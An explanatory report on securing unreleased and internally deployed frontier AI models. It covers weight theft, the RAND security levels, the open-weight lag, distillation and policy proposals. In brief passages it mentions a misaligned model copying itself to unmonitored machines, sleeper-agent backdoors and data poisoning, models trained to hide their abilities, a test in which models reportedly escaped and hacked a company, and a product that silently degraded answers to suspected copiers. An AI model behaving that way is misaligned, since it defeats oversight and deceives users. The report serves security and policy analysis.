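# Protecting unreleased and internally used AI models when public models are only months behind

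## What unreleased and internal models are, and what it means to steal one

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have models that the public cannot use. Some are still in training, some are waiting to be released, and some will never go on sale. A thief would most want a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which encode its abilities. Weights are stored as very large files, and anyone who copies them can run the model and alter it.

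Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) explains that anyone may download, inspect, change and run the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model's weights stay with the company that built it and customers usually reach the model through an online service. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, which is why people argue about how much protection closed models deserve.

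### One model's life

While a model trains, its developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint may already be a capable model. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and opened it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Unusually, Anthropic did not plan a general release, on the grounds that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself and would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. By June, a model with weaker hacking skills, Fable 5, was generally available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*.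 The last stage in this sequence is when another developer publishes an open-weight model of equal ability.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Where it falls on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers, through checkpoints | Before the internal lead |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Internal lead begins |
| Limited release | Selected partners | Internal lead continues |
| General release | Any customer, through an online service | Internal lead ends, open lag begins |
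| Open-weight match | Anyone, on their own machines | Open lag ends |

The internal lead is the time from when a developer first uses a model internally until it releases the model publicly. The open lag is the time from that release until an open-weight model matches the model. Someone who stole a model on its first day of internal use would be ahead of every open-weight model by the internal lead plus the open lag.

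Outsiders know little about how long internal leads last. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Delaney and colleagues cite three weeks for GPT-5 and take this as a sign that the internal period has shortened. But three weeks is how long METR, an outside testing organisation, had access to the model, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a note that OpenAI may have used it for longer. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview six weeks after its own staff. Strictly, the model's internal lead has no end date, because Anthropic planned no public release.

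### The kinds of model that developers keep inside

An unreleased model is one that its developer has not made available to the general public. An internally deployed model is one that the developer uses in-house, whether or not it also sells a version. The two categories overlap but are not the same. A finished model that is awaiting launch and that nobody uses yet is unreleased but not internally deployed. A commercial model that employees run with fewer filters and deeper access to company systems is internally deployed, even though customers can buy another version.

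Release candidates are the simplest kind of unreleased model. The main differences from the version customers will get are that they exist earlier and their safeguards may be unfinished.

Models for in-house work differ more. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that urges stronger protection for internal models, calls them infrastructure models. They are built for the company's own workflows, with no expectation of release, and may do AI research, watch for anomalies or monitor other models for dangerous behaviour. Their access often sets them apart. A model that automates research needs the company's code, its training systems and computing power to run experiments. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow reluctant to sell models that materially speed up AI research, since a sale would help competitors too. If this forecast is right, the internal lead will grow longest for the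 models that rivals most want.

Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety training and filters and so answer requests that it refuses. Testers need these versions because they cannot measure what a model can do when it refuses to answer. In a trial on virology protocols, Anthropic compared people who used a helpful-only copy of Mythos Preview with others who had the older Claude Opus 4.6 or no AI. A thief who took such a copy would not have to remove the safeguards.

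Some versions have extra skill as well as fewer limits. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Cyber further training for security work and loosened its restrictions. GPT-5.5 Cyber, announced three weeks later, is mainly more permissive, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Vetted defenders outside the company can use both, so these models are only partly internal. Developers go further with copies they keep private. They train some on hazardous material, such as biological data, to learn the most a bad actor could get from the model, and others to cheat or hide their abilities so that researchers can study the behaviour. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that two unreleased models ran without the usual safeguards in an OpenAI security test, and that one of them was more capable than OpenAI's public model.

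Many of these derivatives are small projects inside one team. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that some may never go through a capability evaluation. Companies tie their stricter security rules to evaluation results, so an untested variant cannot trigger those rules.

### Four things an attacker may gain

"Stealing a model" can mean several different things, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

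A thief gains the most by stealing a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard work on the subject, by the American research organisation RAND, explains why. Building a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) takes computing power, data and a stock of technical improvements. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture (the arrangement of the network that the weights fit into), which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Whoever holds the copy can then train away the safety behaviour, use the model for AI research or misuse it on a large scale. The developer has no control over how the copy is used, and nobody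 can recall it.

Unauthorised use is a lesser gain, because the attacker gets the model to work for them while it stays on its owner's machines. An owner who notices can cut the intruder off, and the intruder has no weights to retrain. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec set up to pose as an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, including the full instructions of an attack program that would use a hijacked model to plan and carry out break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of such a model pays for the computing, while the attacker stays anonymous and escapes the account bans that a provider would impose. This can happen to restricted models too, as when an unauthorised group reportedly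 reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for building better models, and they are held in code, documents and people's heads. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Someone who steals insights still needs chips and data to train a working model. But the insights may improve every later model, and they are harder to guard than weights. RAND notes that a model's architecture, in particular, is a small piece of information that many employees need to know and an engineer can memorize. RAND concentrates on weights partly because it considers them easier to defend.

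The fourth gain is a model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another and so copies some of that model's abilities. The technique is legitimate and common, but American agencies object to its covert use. In an advisory of 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists misused accounts and proxy networks among the alleged methods. The resulting imitation may fall short of the original, but distillation saves much of the cost of developing the same skills independently.

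Distillation also requires answers to train on. A rival can get these from a public model by querying it, but can't get them from a model that only employees can query unless someone breaks in or the developer releases it. Distillation therefore affects the open lag more than the internal lead. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, whom Just Security quotes, attributes part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to distillation. If he is right, the open lag is short partly because developers of open models can train on the answers of closed ones.

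### RAND's five security levels

RAND built its scale from interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It then listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessed passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins, and estimated which of them each class could carry out. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed to stop the matching class of attacker, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

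| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
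| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

Two of the boundaries are important for internal models. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company at that level has little defence against its own staff or someone who has taken over an employee's laptop. SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority the operation is for the attacker. SL4 should stop operations that a leading state can run more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 concerns the handful that the state cares about most. A state that thought a model decisive would presumably include its theft in that handful.

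Limiting outgoing data is one of the stronger measures. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so if the hardware lets data out only slowly, a thief needs a long time to extract them and the defenders have longer to notice. The experts disagreed even about this measure. Some thought it was extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely hinder legitimate work.

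The scale is most reliable at its lowest levels, SL1 and SL2, on which RAND's interviewees largely agreed. They disagreed about the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought achieving it would require help from national security agencies. The level a given model needs depends on how much harm its theft would cause, which the scale does not measure.

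RAND was writing about models that must be online for customers at all hours, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A purely internal model serves no customers, so it avoids that limit. Delaney and colleagues think outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. They worry more about employees and contractors.

### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both can be true if a leak does not count as a theft, but the leaks show that weights can get out permanently.

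The closest thing to a later case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers but does not build frontier models itself. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders obtained billing data, login secrets, datasets and "other AI-related data". Two weaker sources report wider access. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, mentions access to partly built models in some cases. According to the headline of Cedar News' *Fireworks AI breidt bekendmaking over datalek uit met datasets en modelgewichten* (2026), the company extended its disclosure to include model weights. If they are right, intruders have reached some customers' weights. None of the three sources lists a frontier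 developer's model among the losses.

A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that models are secure. Skilled state intruders often stay undetected for years, and many of RAND's national security interviewees said the public never hears about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of. A government that had copied an unreleased model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

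### What is protection worth?

RAND sees no value in securing any particular copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. The dispute over unreleased models concerns weights that are still secret but that a public model will soon match. A thief who takes such a model seems to gain little more than a few months' lead. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and by its own account hasty post, Banerjee doubts that stealing weights would be profitable, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows one exception, for a stolen model that was not yet public and that offers the best performance for its price.

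*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the possible loss much higher, at years of technological advantage. That is hard to reconcile with open models being only months behind, unless the models worth stealing are far ahead of those on sale, or a stolen model helps its new owner build the next one faster. Whether either is true settles much of the argument over how much money and research speed a developer should give up to guard a model when something similar will soon be free to download.

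## The view that a short lag leaves little to protect

On this view, securing a model's weights only delays misuse, and the delay has become too short to be worth much. A thief can misuse a stolen model from the first day, but once a model of equal ability is free to download, anyone can do the same, and guarding the original no longer prevents that misuse.

Suppose a stolen model causes harm h each month until an open model matches it after T months. Preventing the theft avoids h × T of harm, which is 12h if T is 12 months and 4h if T is 4 months. The shorter lag cuts the benefit by two thirds, but security still requires the same isolated networks and slower research. The benefit is smaller still if the theft happens late, because someone who takes the model three months after its release, with an open equal one month away, can do only one month of extra harm. Security also only makes theft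 less likely. With a 4-month lag, a programme that lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points avoids 0.8h of harm on average.

The lag has also shortened in hacking, one of the fields where people most fear misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Open models of equal capability are also easy to misuse. When the safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, the model refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A thief who strips the safeguards from a closed model therefore ends up with something that open-model users already have.

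OpenAI used similar reasoning when it decided to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recounts that OpenAI trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks and went ahead with the release after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. European rules contain a related exemption from security duties for models weaker than open ones.

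Muffett takes this view furthest in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*. He compares weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T restricted legally. Universities copied the code among themselves anyway, and by about 1995 the free system Linux had become a credible replacement. Muffett thinks RAND's advice would suit a company's personnel database but is useless for frontier weights, and that developers should compete by publishing and staying ahead. His history is good evidence that secrets leak and that free substitutes can win. It is weaker evidence about the period before a substitute arrives, which lasted some twenty years for Unix. Unix also did not raise the same fear of misuse, since nobody worried that a student with a copy would use it to attack a hospital.

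### What a thief would gain, according to Banerjee

Dave Banerjee's less sweeping post lists reasons to steal weights and finds most of the commercial ones weak. The first is to sell access, but a state short of chips could not match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee thinks even a stolen model better than anything on sale would not help for long, because the developer would release its own best model and undercut the thief. He wonders in a footnote whether corporate bureaucracy might slow the developer down. Selling access would also risk exposing the theft, since the developer could have trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase and could then try the phrase on the suspect service.

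A thief might also learn how to build such models. Banerjee expects the thief to learn little, because weights reveal the architecture and not much else. He makes an exception for a model that keeps learning while in use or was trained on its developer's internal documents, since the thief could get trade secrets by asking it for them. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of those secrets as well.

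Stolen weights may be hard to run without the accompanying code. One contributor to the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be* guessed that a thief who had only the weights, as a list of named arrays of numbers, would need from many person-months to millions of person-years to run the model, depending on how many new features the architecture had. That range is too wide to be very useful, and the same contributor thought a real thief would probably take important parts of the code too.

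A thief could also sell the weights to another state in the race to build advanced AI. Banerjee says such a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts the weights are worth it. If open models are a couple of months behind, a buyer gains little by paying for the original. The buyer also could not profit from selling access and would learn little about how to build the next model.

Banerjee accepts that some motives for theft remain. Attackers could use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development, and h × T measures that harm. A misaligned model might copy itself to machines where nobody monitors it. Activists might publish the weights on principle, though Banerjee thinks states would not, because the diplomatic consequences would be serious. If a thief published the weights, the damage would be far greater than the formula first suggests, because the open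 lag would end that day and h would have to include the harm done by everyone who misused the model.

Banerjee's main exception is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If OpenAI were using a future GPT-8 internally and it made research five times faster, a lagging country that stole it could get the same speedup and might take the lead. He says that without this effect, even an unreleased model may not be worth much to a thief.

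### Which months do the damage

The formula assigns the same harm to every month of the lag. If most of the harm comes early, shortening the lag removes only the later, less harmful months. The table compares three made-up patterns of harm over the lag, in arbitrary units.

| Pattern of monthly harm | Total over 12 months | Total over 4 months | Benefit lost when the lag falls from 12 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
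| Even: 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 12 | 4 | 67% |
| Halving: 8, 4, 2, 1 … | About 16 | 15 | About 6% |
| Rising: 1, 2, 3, 4 … | 78 | 10 | 87% |

Harm would follow the halving pattern if defenders quickly repaired whatever the model could break, and the rising pattern if attackers needed time to learn how to use the model.

A ten-day scan in mid-October 2026 gives some evidence of what a capable hacking model can do in its first weeks. OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the scan produced 948 working exploits, each able to turn an ordinary account into full control of the machine, for about $1.2 million in computing credits. OpenAI is reporting the flaws so that developers can fix them, but a thief with the same model could have had a similar stock of attacks before anyone had a patch.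 An attacker needs some access to the machine before using these exploits, which limits what they can do alone.

Patches are also slow to reach users. In mid-October, Linux developers fixed a different, more dangerous flaw that attackers can trigger remotely without logging in. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, still listed themselves as vulnerable. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points suggest that the early harm would be heavy and would fade more slowly than in the halving pattern.

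### What defenders do with the time

UK AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander puts closed models about six months ahead of open ones and thinks that if the closed models are safe, they will have those months to warn people about a dangerous open model and help plan for it. He is discussing open release, but a theft would remove the warning time because the thief would have the frontier model immediately. If the theft stayed secret, defenders wouldn't know they had lost that time.

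Alexander is less worried about criminals, because he expects governments to do a great deal after the first small disaster, even if they do little before it. Hackers might cause some billions of dollars of damage, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He expects the same pattern with bioterrorism, because AI would make an attacker twice as deadly before it made one a thousand times as deadly. He grants that the strongest objection is that bioterrorists are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may try an attack between those two points.

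If he is right about the public reaction, total harm from misuse is limited, which supports the sceptics of weight security. But his forecast of a ban weakens their case, because the lag stays short only if developers keep publishing strong models. If governments stopped them after a disaster, a free model of equal capability might never appear, T would grow, and a stolen model would keep its value for as long as the ban lasted.

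Anthropic has run something like a trial of what defenders can do with a delay. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and maintainers had patched 75. This was early in the usual 90-day repair period, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

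The backlog was much larger by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, up only 15 from two months earlier. VulnCheck sells security data and is openly sceptical of the project, but Anthropic concedes much of the point. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, as of October, Anthropic had checked by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Some of the findings are also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

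The count of 217 is probably too low, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic. It also excludes flaws that partner companies fixed in their own products. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a paper that compared 13 of those companies with 267 Chinese technology firms without access to Mythos. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than the comparison would predict. The gain fell to about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. The lower figure is probably fairer, though Anthropic chose the participants and disclosed flaws are not always repaired.

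So a delay seems to help companies that can repair their own code much more than it helps volunteer projects. When companies patch quickly, the early months matter most, so even a short lag is still worth defending. The simple formula h × T is roughly right where flaws stay open, because the fifth month is then about as dangerous as the first.

Another reason for doubt is VulnCheck's finding that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. But Anthropic's partners had the model and criminals, as far as anyone knows, mostly did not, so the figure is not evidence of what a thief would have done with the model.

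The value of a delay depends on how much software gets fixed during it. Nathan Lambert raised this point in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced the model. He asked how much people could clean up with months of private access, and what would never get fixed. For software that never gets fixed, a delay only postpones the harm. Lambert still welcomes the wait before open developers reproduce a closed model's abilities, which he estimates at 6 to 18 months, as a good balance between safety and openness.

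Lambert also expects the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, which would lengthen T and weaken the sceptics' case by their own formula. But he guesses that most hacking skill comes from being very good at coding, which developers can teach with public data, so open models may stay fairly close in hacking. AISI's later measurements fit that guess. However, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol jumped above the earlier trend in hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cautions that past lags may therefore be a poor guide to when open models will match them.

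Anyone who has the weights also needs the hardware to run them. Lambert estimates, very roughly, that a model of Mythos's size would need about a hundred high-end chips, at a cost of about $10,000 a day. That would keep out most amateurs, whether they stole the weights or downloaded an equally capable open model, but it would hardly hinder a state.

### Whether an open equal is equal at the dangerous tasks

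The T in the formula should be the time until an open model can do the same damage. General benchmarks may underestimate this time. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the results on private tests are probably the better guide.

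The gap was wider still on the hardest hacking tasks in July 2026, when Moonshot AI was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave the model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to build attacks. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step break-in, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

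The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve a challenge in Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios, but it had no confirmed success in open-ended research on real targets.

Distillation may explain why a model can do well on general tests and badly on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. This is a hypothesis, and Moonshot could close the gap by other means. If the hypothesis is right, open developers will be slowest to match the abilities that make a stolen model dangerous.

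Newer open models have come closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In November the testing company Vals compared a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with an open DeepSeek model on two simulated networks. Mediafax reports that the OpenAI model met 81% of the goals and DeepSeek 73%. On the harder network, where the attacker had to cross from one company into another, GPT-6 Sol scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek 21. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make up for some of the difference in scores by trying more often.

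In another November test, two Chinese open models matched or beat five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at exploiting flaws in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security, which ran the test, planted the flaws and used the models inside its own attack software. The result supports the sceptics on routine break-ins, but it is weak evidence about attacks on hardened targets such as Chrome.

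The right T therefore differs from task to task. Suppose open models match a closed one after 4 months on tasks that account for a quarter of the harm, and after 12 months on tasks that account for the rest. Preventing a theft then saves 10h, whereas using a headline lag of 4 months for every task would give 4h.

### A model already on sale

These calculations all measure the lag from the day of public release, which is appropriate when the stolen model is already available to customers. For an unreleased model, the period of internal use should be added. If a developer uses a model privately for six months and an equally capable open model appears four months after release, a thief who steals the model on the first day has it for ten months before the open model appears. The harm per month may also be higher, because few people outside the company will have begun to prepare for abilities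 they don't know exist.

The formula fails completely in the case Banerjee treats as an exception. The formula assumes that the harm from a theft stops once everyone can download an equal model, but a rival that had used the stolen model to build a better one would still have that better model.

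## The view that unreleased models must be protected to deny rivals a head start

A small group of American policy researchers focuses mainly on a case Banerjee treats as an exception, an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. They worry less about the damage a thief could do with a stolen model than about how far it would advance a rival developer or state.

Their argument has five steps, and they are not equally certain.

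| Step | Fact or forecast |
|---|---|
| Developers put their strongest models to work in-house first | Fact today, forecast for future models |
| No open-weight model matches those models yet | Fact for models stronger than anything on sale |
| Outsiders cannot distil a model that they cannot query | Fact, unless someone breaks in |
| Some of these models speed up AI research | Fact, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
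| A rival who steals one gains its abilities and then also progresses faster | Forecast |

There is good evidence that developers use their best models in-house before releasing them. Acharya and Delaney report in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which it held back for months. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that the best in-house models of early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues expect developers to use the most advanced future systems internally first too.

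No open model matches an unreleased model that is stronger than anything on sale, as long as open models trail those on sale. But an open model may already match some in-house models, such as a copy of a public model without its safeguards. Comparing a stolen model with open models also isn't enough to show how much a rival developer would gain, because the rival has unreleased models of its own. Its head start would be the gap between the stolen model and the best model it already has, which outsiders can't measure.

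A developer that sells a model has to identify customers who are trying to copy it. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5, which silently limited its answers to users suspected of trying to replicate the technology. The company apologised on 11 June 2026 after the practice came to light, according to Ferren in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*. An in-house model has no outside customers to watch, but people can still leak access by mistake. In July 2025 a member of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, Acharya and Delaney report.

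The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is mixed. By 2025 Google was generating over a quarter of its new code with AI. According to the America First Policy Institute, Anthropic reports that its staff each wrote eight times as much production code in the second quarter of 2026 as they averaged before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. These figures are weak evidence about the speed of research, because a company that writes more code doesn't necessarily learn proportionally more about how to build models.

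Acharya and Delaney go further and forecast that AI systems could soon handle a substantial part of AI research by themselves. They relied on METR's finding that the length of the software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a later British government assessment that abilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months, so progress seems to have been faster than Acharya and Delaney assumed.

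Nobody has publicly documented a developer stealing a model and using it to catch up with the owner. A rival would need chips for experiments, people who could interpret the results, and enough of the accompanying code to run the model. The claim that a stolen model would speed up a rival's later progress does the most to justify expensive security, but it has the least evidence of the five steps in the argument.

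### Why steal a model before its release?

Covino and Delaney make this case to policymakers in The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* (2025), written when experts put Chinese AI 7 to 10 months behind American AI. They argue that public products such as ChatGPT get the attention, but the real risk to American interests is the theft of unreleased models. They single out future releases still in testing and specialised models that power AI research.

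Proponents of this view expect China to use a stolen model in several ways. Its armed forces already use American open models and would probably use a stolen one too. Its hackers could use the model to write malware that evades detection or to find unknown software flaws, and its developers could use it to produce training data for their next models or to automate research.

Covino and Delaney think Chinese companies could also distil a stolen American model into smaller ones, as DeepSeek did with the reasoning ability of its large R1 model. They call this approach "take and transfer". The smaller models would need less hardware, which would help China get round American controls on chip exports, and Chinese companies could sell similar abilities at much lower prices.

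A state short of chips could use a stolen model to train a smaller copy that needs fewer chips to run, which partly answers Banerjee's objection that such a state could not profit from stolen weights. But the thief must first run the large model many times to produce the answers used to train the copy, and the copy may lose some of the original's ability. Small copies also help more with selling a product than with research, because a developer still needs chips for its experiments.

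Covino and Delaney also say theft could bring China "long-term technological parity". One theft would not do that by itself, because the owner keeps training and the stolen copy is outdated within months. For parity to last, the thief would have to steal repeatedly, or the copy would have to speed up the thief's research enough to keep pace. The claim therefore depends on the forecast about AI research.

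Acharya and Delaney say that a country that wants to move from fast follower to leader must steal models "hot off the GPU racks", as soon as they finish training. If it steals a model months later, after release, it only catches up with what the public can already use. They add that if China stole a system able to automate research, its stronger energy supply and willingness to build on a large scale could shift the balance of technological power in its favor. China would still need chips, which American export controls are meant to deny it.

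One of their examples, "Gemini for Google", comes close to Banerjee's exception for models trained on their developer's internal documents. Google's engineers use this coding assistant, which the company trained on proprietary data. So an in-house model may reveal algorithmic insights that a public one does not contain.

An intruder could also help a rival by damaging a model. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when given a particular trigger. A 2023 study found that as few as 100 poisoned examples in the training data could manipulate a model's output. Acharya and Delaney worry most about sabotage of a model that helps to train its successors, because the fault could pass from one generation to the next while competitors pulled ahead. Both studies were experiments, and a real saboteur would also have to avoid detection by the developer's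 staff. But the results mean a developer trying to keep its lead must control who can change its models and training data as well as who can copy them.

### What these researchers ask of government

Developers already have a commercial incentive to guard their best models, but Acharya and Delaney give three reasons for governments to get involved too. First, SL5 protection would cost more than any single company could afford and would slow its research, so a less careful competitor might get ahead. Second, some of the work, such as fixing bugs in widely used free software, benefits the whole industry, and each company would rather leave it to the others. Third, good security takes years to build, so a company that waits for a breach before investing may start too late.

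The head-start argument also implies that a company weighing only its own losses will spend too little on protecting its models. If a rival state steals a model, the developer loses some sales, but its country may lose a military or economic advantage that the company's accounts don't include.

Covino and Delaney want officials to start by finding out what models AI companies have, including those they never intend to release, because otherwise Chinese hackers might know more about America's best AI than its own security leaders do. They ask the intelligence agencies to look for state operations against AI developers and to warn the companies quickly, through classified briefings where necessary. They want the security agencies to publish voluntary guidelines for protecting in-house models, based on the American manual for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and they suggest working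 with industry on rules for models trained or stored abroad. They also want the president to declare AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency in charge, and to encourage companies to set up a centre for sharing threat information.

Most of the proposed protection is advice and information. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), Acharya and Delaney judge that the industry's security is probably inadequate against the most capable attackers. They urge the industry to learn from nuclear and biological research, and they ask the government to evaluate more in-house systems. In their essay for AI Frontiers, they also recommend practice attacks that imitate a state's methods and, for some companies, security clearances for key staff. They also want the US government to require companies to disclose more about their most capable in-house models and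 how they protect them.

The federal government has since done part of this. In June 2026, President Trump told national security agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI, and an executive order set up voluntary government testing before release. But the America First Policy Institute argues that the testing framework covers models that companies plan to release and not those they keep internal. Also in June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name. According to some reports, a successor to Mythos finished training late that month and faced no such controls.

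Agreement with this view is narrower than the number of publications suggests. Delaney co-wrote nearly all the work that argues for it in detail, and much of that work comes from one think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The America First Policy Institute provides some independent support, since it reached a similar view from a different political position.

### The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's security standard

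An argument in May 2025 concerned whether the theft of a research model matters if nobody uses the model as a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied a model's security to its abilities. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would protect it to a standard called ASL-3, which covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and states that used broad, untargeted methods. Protection against state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic would come only with ASL-4, which Anthropic would require at the latest when a model could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

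On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders ASL-3 had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also excluded any insider who had access to the systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced ASL-3 protections.

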